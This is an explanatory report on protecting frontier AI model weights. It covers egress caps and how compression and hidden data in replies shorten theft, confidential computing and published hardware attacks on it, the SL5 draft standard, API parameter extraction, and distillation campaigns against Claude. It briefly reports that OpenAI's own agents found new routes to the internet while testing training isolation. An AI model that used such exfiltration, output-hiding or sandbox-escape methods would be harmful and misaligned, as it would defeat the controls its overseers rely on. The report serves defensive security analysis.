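The paper's main claim, sixteenfold compression with little loss, is based on the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model, which was actually compressed about fourteenfold. Repairing this version took only about 0.01% as much text as the original training. It became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, so the exam score probably understates the damage.

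The larger model lost far more, 22 points at elevenfold compression. But it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could shrink 160-fold. They measured how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals, but did not test whether it still worked.

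Sixteenfold is also too high for a model that a lab has already compressed. The illustrative 1 TB model has a trillion weights of 8 bits each. Compressing them to 1.15 bits each would shrink the model to 144 GB, a seventh of its size, and stealing it at 1 megabit a second would take 13 days instead of 6. A defender should still plan for the shorter time, because compression methods may improve.

### What compression does to theft times

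Brown and colleagues then modelled the theft of a model with 3.6 TB of weights from a service with 100 million daily users. They assumed that the attacker could control at most 200,000 accounts before the lab noticed, and could hide data in at most a tenth of what those accounts received. The table gives the shortest theft times under these assumptions.

| What each user receives per day | No compression | Sixteenfold compression |
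|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 1 year |
| The text and one image | 118 days | 7 days |
| The above and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 9 hours |
| The above and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 14 minutes |

The type of output matters even more than compression, because a cap loose enough for video gives almost no protection to weights on the same servers. Labs can reduce this problem by running the language model on different servers from the models that generate images, voice and video. Only text then has to leave the language model's servers, although the video model's weights remain exposed.

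The benefit of a slow theft also depends on how good the lab is at detecting it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. For the text-only service, the thief's chance of success is then

0.999⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.2% without compression, and 0.999³⁷⁵ ≈ 69% with it

If the lab had a 1% chance of detecting the theft each day, the second figure would fall to about 2%. A cap without good monitoring may therefore achieve little. However, this simple model excludes two effects. An attacker who moves data faster is easier to catch, and compressing the weights on the lab's own servers could also attract attention.

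### Three defences built into the weights

The same study tested three ways of changing the weights themselves.

The first was extra training to make the weights harder to compress. It made the compressed file only about 3 to 10% larger, which would lengthen a 6-day theft to 6.6 days at most.

The second defence was a moving target, in which the lab regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. Brown and colleagues found that an attacker could easily undo this for a single layer. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, but they concluded that the defence is not enough by itself.

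The third was a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where the lab installed that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and Brown and colleagues could still read it perfectly after further training. They did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

The watermark does not slow a theft, but if a lab gave each of its hosts a differently marked copy, the lab could tell which host a leaked file came from. It would have to obtain the stolen weights to read the mark, so this would help with a public leak but do little against a state that kept its copy secret.

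### Making the replies smaller and checking them

The defender can also use compression. In Redwood Research's proposed scheme, the lab keeps the valuable model behind the cap and puts a weaker model on both sides. The weaker model predicts most of each reply, so the servers behind the cap send only what is needed to correct its predictions. A gateway outside the cap then reconstructs the full text for the customer.

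Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested this kind of compression on real chatbot conversations. A small model adapted to the topic compressed replies to about a tenth of their size as tokens, or roughly 1.5 bits per token, without changing a word. At that rate, the service with 10,000 tokens a second would need about 0.015 megabits a second, plus some overhead for each message. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 17 years to send 1 TB of weights, or about a year if the weights were compressed sixteenfold. On these figures, compression helps the defender slightly more than the thief.

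The two copies of the weaker model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, which is difficult because different accelerators round numbers differently, as Anthropic found when it ran Claude on several chip families. A single mismatch can garble the rest of a reply.

The paper also tested a far tighter limit, in which a large Claude model answered ten yes-or-no questions from a small one and so sent only ten bits. Depending on the test, the small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had failed but larger models had solved. The method is still far from replacing normal service, because much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work and the large model had seen the correct answers. On the very hard exam *Humanity's Last Exam*, the small model solved 7.9% of those problems with the large model's help and 6.5% when it answered its own questions.

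Another approach is to check replies for hidden data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* proposes looking for text that a language model finds improbable, but a skilled attacker can hide data in replies that look natural. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter check. Models choose tokens using random numbers, which a computer can reproduce from a starting value called a seed. A separate, trusted server uses the same seed to check whether the model would have chosen each token, allowing for normal small rounding differences.

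On a model with 30 billion parameters, this check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the traffic to hide data in. If a service sends out about 1 TB a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. Compressing the weights sixteenfold would cut that to less than two weeks, so the check works best together with a tight cap on outgoing data. The check could also detect faults like the ones that affected Claude in August 2025, which may help a lab justify the cost.

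### Why caps are harder to enforce in a cloud

A lab that rents data centres has to copy its own weights over the network each time it opens a new region. At 1 megabit a second, each copy would take 93 days, so the lab needs a faster route for these transfers. A thief who gains control of that route can avoid the cap. Encrypting the file helps if the thief cannot also get the key.

When a lab runs many replicas of a model, the cap on outgoing data has to apply to all the servers together. If each of 10,000 servers had its own cap of 1 megabit a second, a thief who controlled them all could take a different ten-thousandth of the weights from each, about 100 MB, and finish in 13 minutes.

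A combined cap is difficult to set up across several companies. If ten hosts each allow 1 megabit a second, the total is 10 megabits a second, and stealing 1 TB takes 9 days instead of 93. The thief would need to break into all ten, but an account that controls the lab's orchestration software might reach many of them at once. Each host also runs its own network equipment. If the lab enforces the cap in software on a rented server, an attacker inside the host may be able to get around it.

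A very slow leak spread over many conversations is harder to detect. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* considered a service that leaks 128 hidden bytes of a 0.64 TB model in every session. Leaking the whole model would take more than 40 years at 10 million sessions a month, but about five months at a billion. Slowing theft down can be enough, since a model that takes two years to steal may be out of date by the time the thief has it, but five months is too short for this to help much.

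### Cutting the connection

The strictest egress limit is to disconnect the network completely. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of requirements for RAND's highest security level, written with help from security staff at several labs. Under the draft, weights stay in enclaves inside an air-gapped network, and each enclave occupies a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, so an intruder who controls the software cannot raise the limit. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

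The draft assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and calls for other controls where they are not. It also bars public-facing systems from the network, so a lab could follow it for a model its own researchers use, but not for one it sells through an API. Training across several sites would also be very difficult, because the accelerators constantly exchange results. One idea in the draft is to deliver these results physically once a day.

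Training is easier to isolate than a public service because it has no customers waiting for replies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, states that the company's frontier training has no live internet access. This is mainly meant to contain the models, but it also removes a route for thieves. However, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, reports that the company's own AI agents found new paths to the internet when they were assigned to test the isolation.

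Even a perfect network cap doesn't prevent every way of misusing or copying a model. An intruder could run the model on the lab's own servers, and a customer can train an imitation on the model's ordinary replies (distillation). Someone with physical access, such as a host's technician, could also carry the weights out on a pocket-sized drive that holds several terabytes. Redwood Research suggested a data centre with a single entrance, where guards search everyone who leaves. A lab could ask for that at a dedicated site, but it has much less say over who enters and leaves a hyperscaler's building.

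## Keeping weights encrypted while someone else's machine runs them

A technician who steals an encrypted copy of the weights from a data centre can't use it without the key. Labs can encrypt weights on a drive and while they cross a network, but accelerators need unencrypted weights to run the model, so every working replica holds them in that form. There are ways to compute directly on encrypted numbers, but they are still far too slow for a frontier model.

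Confidential computing uses hardware to work around this problem. The chips still compute with unencrypted weights, but they prevent anyone outside a protected boundary from reading them, including the company that owns the machine. RAND's SL4 requires confidential computing, which is the main technical defence against the cloud insiders that Anthropic and Habryka argued about in November 2025.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

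Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. On a rented server with Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, a lab's model would start up roughly like this:

1. The processor creates a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with keys that the host's software never holds.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It checks that Nvidia signed its firmware, records what it loaded, and opens an encrypted connection to the virtual machine.
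3. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation report. The reports contain short fingerprints of the firmware and software that loaded, with signatures that trace back to the chip makers.
4. The lab's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list that the lab has approved.
5. If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the weights in a form that only this virtual machine can open.
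6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them over the encrypted connection to the GPU's memory, which the host cannot read.

If an administrator swaps in altered software, the fingerprints change and the machine does not receive the decryption key. *NVIDIA Releases Zero-Trust AI Factory Reference Architecture* (2026), a short news summary, describes an Nvidia design that uses this check under Kubernetes. Each group of containers runs in its own protected virtual machine, so the lab does not have to trust the server's operating system.

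Labs often use the host's own key management service, and an attacker who controlled that service might be able to release the key without a valid report. A lab that wants protection from its host has to check the report on a key server the host doesn't control.

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that they do, but their list of what the hardware encrypts includes only connections: the link to the processor, the channel for commands, and the links between GPUs. Jain and colleagues are therefore probably right that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory and that the GPU only controls who may read them.

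### What the host can still see and do

The host can still switch the machine off, slow it down or refuse to start it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's design, assumes that a hostile host can watch and interfere with the traffic between processor and GPU. Encryption hides the contents of that traffic, but the host can see when requests arrive and how much data moves. According to Jain and colleagues, timing attacks tend to reveal only coarse facts, such as a model's size or architecture.

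Nvidia disables precise timers and most profiling tools in confidential mode so that they can't leak information. The lab's own engineers lose these tools too, which would make a fault like those of August 2025 harder to trace.

Attestation identifies the software that started, but can't establish that it is free of bugs. The virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and has full rights to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into it through a flaw in the serving software is already inside the security boundary. Thiergart and colleagues write in their draft SL5 standard that a host might also leak weights by combining individually permitted operations, and that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

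### Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware

A frontier model is spread over many accelerators, so the protection has to cover the links between them. Nvidia added a protected mode for eight-GPU servers to its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink, the direct link between them. VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the encryption to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia now markets "Confidential Bare Metal", a version for whole physical servers, to frontier model builders.

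Confidential computing's protection ends at the edge of the rack. Jain and colleagues point out that traffic between racks travels over ordinary networks that confidential computing does not encrypt, and that one machine without the feature breaks the isolation of the whole group. A lab can encrypt traffic between racks in software, but this takes more work and processor time.

Amazon's Nitro system can create enclaves, which are isolated virtual machines that prove their identity to Amazon's key service. In 2024 AWS announced plans to extend the encrypted path from these enclaves to its Trainium2 accelerators, and *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists Nitro and Trainium among the hardware that labs can work with today. In November 2025 Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini on TPUs inside protected enclaves to keep users' data private from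 Google's own staff. Protecting a tenant's weights from Google is a different task, though it could use similar hardware.

The most important difference is which company signs the chip's attestation. Nvidia sells GPUs to the host, so its signature gives the lab evidence from a separate company. When a lab rents Trainium from Amazon or TPUs from Google, the host also designed the chip. Attestation could still protect the weights against a dishonest technician, but it would be weak evidence if the lab distrusted the company itself. The evidence would be stronger for TPUs at a site run by Fluidstack, because Google would not be the host.

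### How much slower it is

Measured slowdowns range from almost nothing to more than a third. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a confidential machine from Google Cloud and ran two small models on it. Asad and Grunseid used their own server with eight B200s and changed only whether confidential mode was on.

| Hardware | Model and conditions | Throughput lost | Source |
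|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15.0% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | About 1%, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), long answers | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | The same model, long answers | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
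| Eight B200s | The same model, short answers | 14% | Asad and Grunseid |

Wang and colleagues report their results as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the gap by the slower speed, whereas the table divides by the normal speed, as Asad and Grunseid do. Users also waited 22% longer for the first token from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B.

Most of the variation comes from how the software talks to the GPU. Each command that the processor sends takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A common serving program sends about 185 commands for every step of text generation, so the delay per step is

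185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, a step took 4.5 milliseconds normally and 6.8 in confidential mode, which cut output by a third. Engineers can bundle commands so that the processor sends far fewer to the GPU. They can also let the GPU start the next step while the last token is still being copied back, which confidential mode otherwise prevents. With both changes, the slowdown on a single GPU almost disappears.

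Encrypting the links between GPUs reduces the speed at which they exchange results by about 10%, and software can't remove this slowdown. It affects prompt processing most, so a service that gives short answers slows down more than one that gives long ones. In training, where the GPUs exchange results constantly, steps took 11 to 13% longer in the better configurations and 24% longer in one that used 8-bit numbers.

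Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports 98% of normal performance, which agrees with the best results in the table. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports measured losses of 4 to 8% on H100s. Nvidia has a commercial reason to report a small loss, and Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, may have one too. But they explain where the time goes and also publish their bad results, so the low figures are credible for a well-tuned server.

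These results are weaker evidence for a frontier lab, because none of these groups measured a model that spans several servers. Confidential mode blocks the usual fast route from the network straight into GPU memory, so the data has to pass through the processors at both ends. This would slow down services that do prefill on one group of machines and decode on another, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure by how much.

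According to its accounts, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. If a third of that went to serving customers, making up for a 3% loss with extra accelerators would cost about $100 million a quarter, and making up for a 15% loss nearly $600 million. In a shortage, Anthropic might not be able to get the extra accelerators at all.

### Which labs use it for their own weights

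The leading labs all support confidential computing, at least in principle. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending it to AI accelerators, that Anthropic has co-written a design for confidential inference, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework includes it for the riskiest models. They also report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working to bring it to production on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS.

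These proposals, policies and projects do not include a statement from any lab that its best model already runs this way everywhere. Gekker and colleagues write that the gap between demonstrations and production systems is "substantial", and Jain and colleagues state that most inference today runs without confidential computing, although they give no survey to support this. Anthropic admitted in August 2026 that it could not yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders, which also suggests that it used confidential computing only partially or did not trust the technology to stop them.

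### What researchers have broken

Confidential computing replaces trust in the host with trust in the chip makers. If someone steals a maker's secret keys or finds a flaw in its firmware, the protection can fail without the lab noticing.

In 2025, two groups of researchers broke the processor side of the system with low-cost equipment attached to a server's memory. One attack, Battering RAM, extracted secrets from protected memory on Intel and AMD servers. The other, TEE.fail, worked on newer servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail recovered the complete key that certifies attestation reports on Intel's TDX, the technology behind the confidential virtual machines in the tests above. It also reports that, on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, the attack got around a defence that AMD had added against an earlier kind of leak.

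Intel and AMD both responded that their products aren't designed to stop physical attacks like these. AMD has introduced defences against some attacks on memory, but not all. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a full fix would require changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor, so an update can't fully fix existing servers.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports an attack that used only software, with no physical access, to extract the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors in May 2026. The chips use this secret to derive the key that signs their attestation reports. A software update probably can't replace a secret that is built into the chip, so the safest response for a lab would be to stop accepting reports from that generation. Milan dates from 2021, and new AI servers use later processors.

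A stolen signing key is worse than a leak from one machine because the thief can use it to forge a report for an unprotected machine, and the lab's key server would then release the key to the weights. Habryka had a similar worry, that a host's team might divert a Claude server to a machine it had prepared. A lab can reduce the risk by accepting reports only from individual chips it has registered at known sites.

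*TEE Anchor* notes that the 2025 attacks require installing equipment on the server, so machines in closely guarded data centres are harder to attack. This physical security is a good defence against outsiders but helps much less against the host's own staff, who may be allowed to open the servers and are among the people confidential computing is supposed to keep out. Confidential computing therefore currently protects weights well against an administrator who has only software access, but much less well against a skilled technician who has time alone with the machine.

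### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM, published in June 2026, to defend against attackers who can copy a GPU's memory or watch its connection to the processor but can't log in to the server. Such attackers get raw data without an index, but they can normally reassemble the weights easily because standard software stores them in long, orderly stretches.

CloakLM breaks up this order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence and scattering each layer across memory in 2 MB pieces. It also fills the link to the processor with meaningless traffic so that copying takes longer. The lab's own software keeps a map of the pieces, so the model gives the same answers as before.

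In tests on Nvidia L40S GPUs, Jain and colleagues needed about eight hours to reassemble up to 11 GB of a model from an ordinary memory copy. With CloakLM, they could not reassemble even 64 MB in that time. CloakLM's extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from about 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. They measured no slowdown in answers, but loading took 9 seconds longer for a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 seconds longer for one with 30 billion. If the delay kept growing at that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 minutes longer to load, but a large server could spread the work over more links.

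These numbers rest on limited evidence. Jain and colleagues simulated the attack on the processor link and tested it on a small image classifier. For the memory attack, they tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known answer. A better attacker might use patterns in the weights to find pieces that belong together, much as Brown and colleagues could easily undo the rearrangement of a single layer.

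Unlike confidential computing, CloakLM assumes that the server's operating system, virtualisation software and drivers can be trusted. It also fails if an attacker can read the map. It therefore does little against an administrator who controls the server, but could help against another customer in the same data centre. If a lab combined it with confidential computing, CloakLM would make a copy of the GPU's unencrypted memory harder to use. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft more expensive and do not promise secrecy.

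### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues argue that confidential computing depends on dozens of components and that a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. They interviewed and surveyed more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security priorities and the secure weight module, a more radical idea, eighth. Neither made the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

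A secure weight module would be a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computing with them. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, so an intruder would have no command for copying the weights. The lab would write the weights once into a separate store, and fixed wiring would connect that store to the calculating circuits but not to the outputs. If someone tried to open the device, it would erase its contents. Banks already protect their encryption keys with similar sealed devices, but those do much simpler calculations.

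No such module exists yet for a frontier model. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years to develop casings that could resist a leading state, and expect the complete device to be several years away. They suggest the device should lose less than 10% of normal performance. They also want designers to work out how much the model's answers reveal, since a sealed device does not prevent distillation.

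The design has practical problems too. The illustrative 1 TB model would need at least six sealed modules with 192 GB of memory each, and protected links between them. Circuits built for today's models might not suit the next ones. Making the modules would require wafers and memory when both are scarce, and a lab could not easily use the modules for anything except inference.

### What an SL5 data centre would need

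The draft SL5 standard from Thiergart and colleagues assumes that attackers may tamper with the hardware. Its network rules, including isolated enclaves for weights and hardware limits on outgoing data, would be only part of what is needed.

| Area | What the draft asks for |
|---|---|
| Rooms | Construction to US standards for handling intelligence secrets, with unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, no wireless devices, and interlocking double doors |
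| Racks | Shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power |
| People | Two specially vetted people present at all times, and a constant escort for everyone else, including suppliers' technicians |
| Links between sites | Two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers |
| Accelerators | Their own identity keys, control over their own memory, encrypted links, approved code only, and protection against tampering wherever weights are readable |

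Blackwell does not meet the standard in the last row because the CPU's protected environment, which TEE.fail broke, still controls part of the GPU's isolation and code checking. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks. Chip makers have to include the missing protections before a design is final, so labs need to ask for them years in advance.

The task force behind the draft wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It thanks security leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Fluidstack, among others, but notes that they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft. Government work is at an earlier stage. In July, the US standards agency NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of security gaps in AI data centres. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month (2026) included talks on the SL5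 draft and a RAND standard for SL3. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require enough protection against leaking radio signals.

### The price for a lab that rents whatever it can get

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimate. For a lab like Anthropic, the largest cost would probably come from having to turn down computing capacity.

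Confidential computing alone makes mixed hardware harder to use. Each chip family has its own kind of attestation report, and Gekker and colleagues write that no common standard exists for checking them. Anthropic would need separate key-release rules for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and soon AMD hardware, and would have to revise them after every firmware update. It would also have to keep its most valuable weights off any machine that failed attestation.

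SL5 would exclude far more capacity. A lab can't put shielded rooms and its own escorts into a data centre it may have to leave on 90 days' notice, and few hosts would rebuild a working site for such a tenant. SpaceX's GPUs are recent enough for confidential mode, but if Anthropic required SL5 buildings for all its computing, it would have to give them up, and probably most of what it rents from the hyperscalers too.

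Dedicated sites are a better fit because a lab can specify the walls, doors and guards before construction starts. Even there, the lab has to settle security features with chip makers years ahead, which conflicts with Anthropic's plan to secure buildings first and choose the chips later.

A cheaper plan would be to build one SL5 site for research and serve customers from ordinary data centres with confidential computing. This is close to the intent of the draft, which is written mainly for a lab whose models do most of its research and whose best model is therefore worth more inside the company than on sale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep running inference at SL5 at all (*Security*, 2025). But the plan works only if the SL5 site and the ordinary data centres hold different weights. If a lab sold its best model through an API, copies would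 be running in ordinary data centres, and the SL5 site would protect only its own copy.

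## Copying a model and stealing access through the API

Shielded rooms and encrypted memory protect a model's weights, but anyone with an account can still buy the model's answers through the API. A competitor that collects enough of these answers can learn how the model behaves, even though the weights stay on the server.

People abuse API access in four main ways. They can calculate some of the weights from the model's answers, or use the answers to train an imitation. They can use a key or account that belongs to someone else, or pay a reseller for access that the lab has refused them. Stolen and resold accounts also make large-scale copying possible.

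### Calculating weights from answers

Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The last layer produces these scores by multiplying a shorter list of internal numbers by a matrix of weights, W:

scores = W × internal numbers

A model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,048 internal numbers, so the tokens' scores can't all vary independently. Suppose a toy model has three tokens and two internal numbers. The first two tokens' scores are the internal numbers themselves, and the third token's score is their sum. Internal numbers of 2 and 5 give scores of 2, 5 and 7, while 1 and 3 give 1, 3 and 4. Anyone who sees enough of these scores will notice that the third is always the sum of the other two, and will then know how many internal numbers the model has and how the rows of W relate to each other.

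Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to real OpenAI models. The API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers used this bonus to push four tokens at a time into the top five, which let them read those tokens' scores relative to the model's first choice. They repeated this for other tokens and prompts.

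Recovering the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage, both small and now retired. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers measured only the hidden dimension, which is how many numbers the model passes to its last layer. This cost $200 for one version and $800 for the other. They estimated that recovering the whole layer would have cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the measurements.

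The last layer is a small part of a large model. In Meta's LLaMA 65B, it has about 262 million weights (32,000 tokens × 8,192 internal numbers), or 0.4% of the total. The version of the layer that the attack recovers also differs from the original by an unknown mixing of the internal numbers.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them, which blocked the attack or made it more expensive. The paper does not specify each company's changes, but it lists possible defenses and their drawbacks. Removing the bonus feature would stop the attack but hurt developers who use the feature to control a model's output. Banning requests that combine the bonus with probabilities would make the attack about ten times more expensive. Adding noise to the scores could make the model less useful.

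Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layers before the last one, because those layers are not simple multiplications. Since then, there appears to be no public case of anyone recovering a complete frontier model through its API. Every attempt to copy Claude that Anthropic described in September 2026 used distillation, so parameter recovery currently looks like a much smaller threat.

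### Training an imitation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the replies and trains another model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic calls distillation illicit when another company does it covertly, on an industrial scale and without permission. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

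OpenAI has complained about the practice since early 2025. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that it had been targeted, and Google cited an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic blamed Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

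Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave much larger numbers than Google's. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000.

In a June letter to two leading US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of using 25,000 fake accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, and by September the count was far higher. The table shows the campaigns for which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a total.

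| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic accuses it of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Making Claude write out its reasoning, then training Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | Secretly answering its own customers with Claude and saving some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Doing the same to some customers who used coding tools |
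| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Extracting Claude's reasoning and using Claude to clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replaying its own customers' sessions through Claude |

The totals overstate how much training data the companies collected, because Moonshot also used Claude to serve its customers and may have saved only part of that traffic. The totals also cover different periods, so the table is not a reliable ranking.

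Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but a request from one of them went to an American company instead. In that request, the customer, who Anthropic believes was probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to analyse one person's movements.

### How Anthropic traced the campaigns

A single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns.

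Anthropic linked the accounts to companies through IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. Some metadata pointed to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and some matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

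The case is plausible, but outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because the company supports US limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation makes them more necessary. It is also difficult to attribute the traffic to individual companies, because some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun. Anthropic's list includes the first five, plus Xiaomi and SenseTime. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which also targeted OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

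Some details in the advisory are careless. It states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, months after R1, so they could have helped only with later versions. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download and build on. These errors don't undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for exactly which model was copied when.

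DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In September, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026).

### How close an imitation gets to the original

Someone who steals weights has the original model, with all its abilities, and can run it immediately. A company that distils gets a different model, which learns from the original only through its replies to the prompts the company sends. The company also needs a capable model to start from and accelerators to train it. When the original improves, the company has to collect new replies to keep up, which gives the lab another chance to stop it.

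A rough calculation suggests that distillation can replace data for the later stages of a model's training, but not for the first. If Claude's replies to Alibaba averaged 1,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges would contain 151 billion tokens of replies. That is about 1% of the text in a modern model's first stage of training, which commonly uses more than 10 trillion tokens, but it is a very large amount for the later stages, which teach a model to reason, write code and use tools. At an illustrative $25 per million tokens, the replies would have cost under $4 million, plus the cost of the prompts.

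People disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. The US agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic reports that its own experiments found large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it did not publish the size of the gains. In April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

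Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. It also cites the Brookings Institution's suggestion that distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs get so close with much less computing power. The lag could result from copying, since the original has to come first, or from companies doing their own research with fewer chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that none of the disclosures measures how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

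The best test would be to train the same starting model twice, with and without Claude's replies, and compare the results. Nobody has published such a test for the models in question. Distillation probably saves a competent lab a lot of work in the later stages of training, but it is unlikely to turn a weak lab into a frontier one.

A distilled copy can be dangerous even if it is worse than the original. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the copy, so the copy's owner would have to build new ones.

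### Stolen keys

Anyone who has an API key can use it. If a key is stolen, the thief's requests look to the lab like the customer's, and the customer may not notice the theft until the bill arrives.

Developers sometimes leave keys inside the apps they publish. Anthropic describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for passwords and keys. Anthropic suspects that he and other hackers worked with ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The hackers also took keys to AI services from companies' software suppliers, and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

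A customer can limit the damage from a stolen API key by giving each key a spending cap, replacing keys often and allowing them to be used only from its own network. These measures are easy for a large company with a security team, but a small developer may find them a nuisance, particularly if a cap stops a working product on a busy day.

### Resold access

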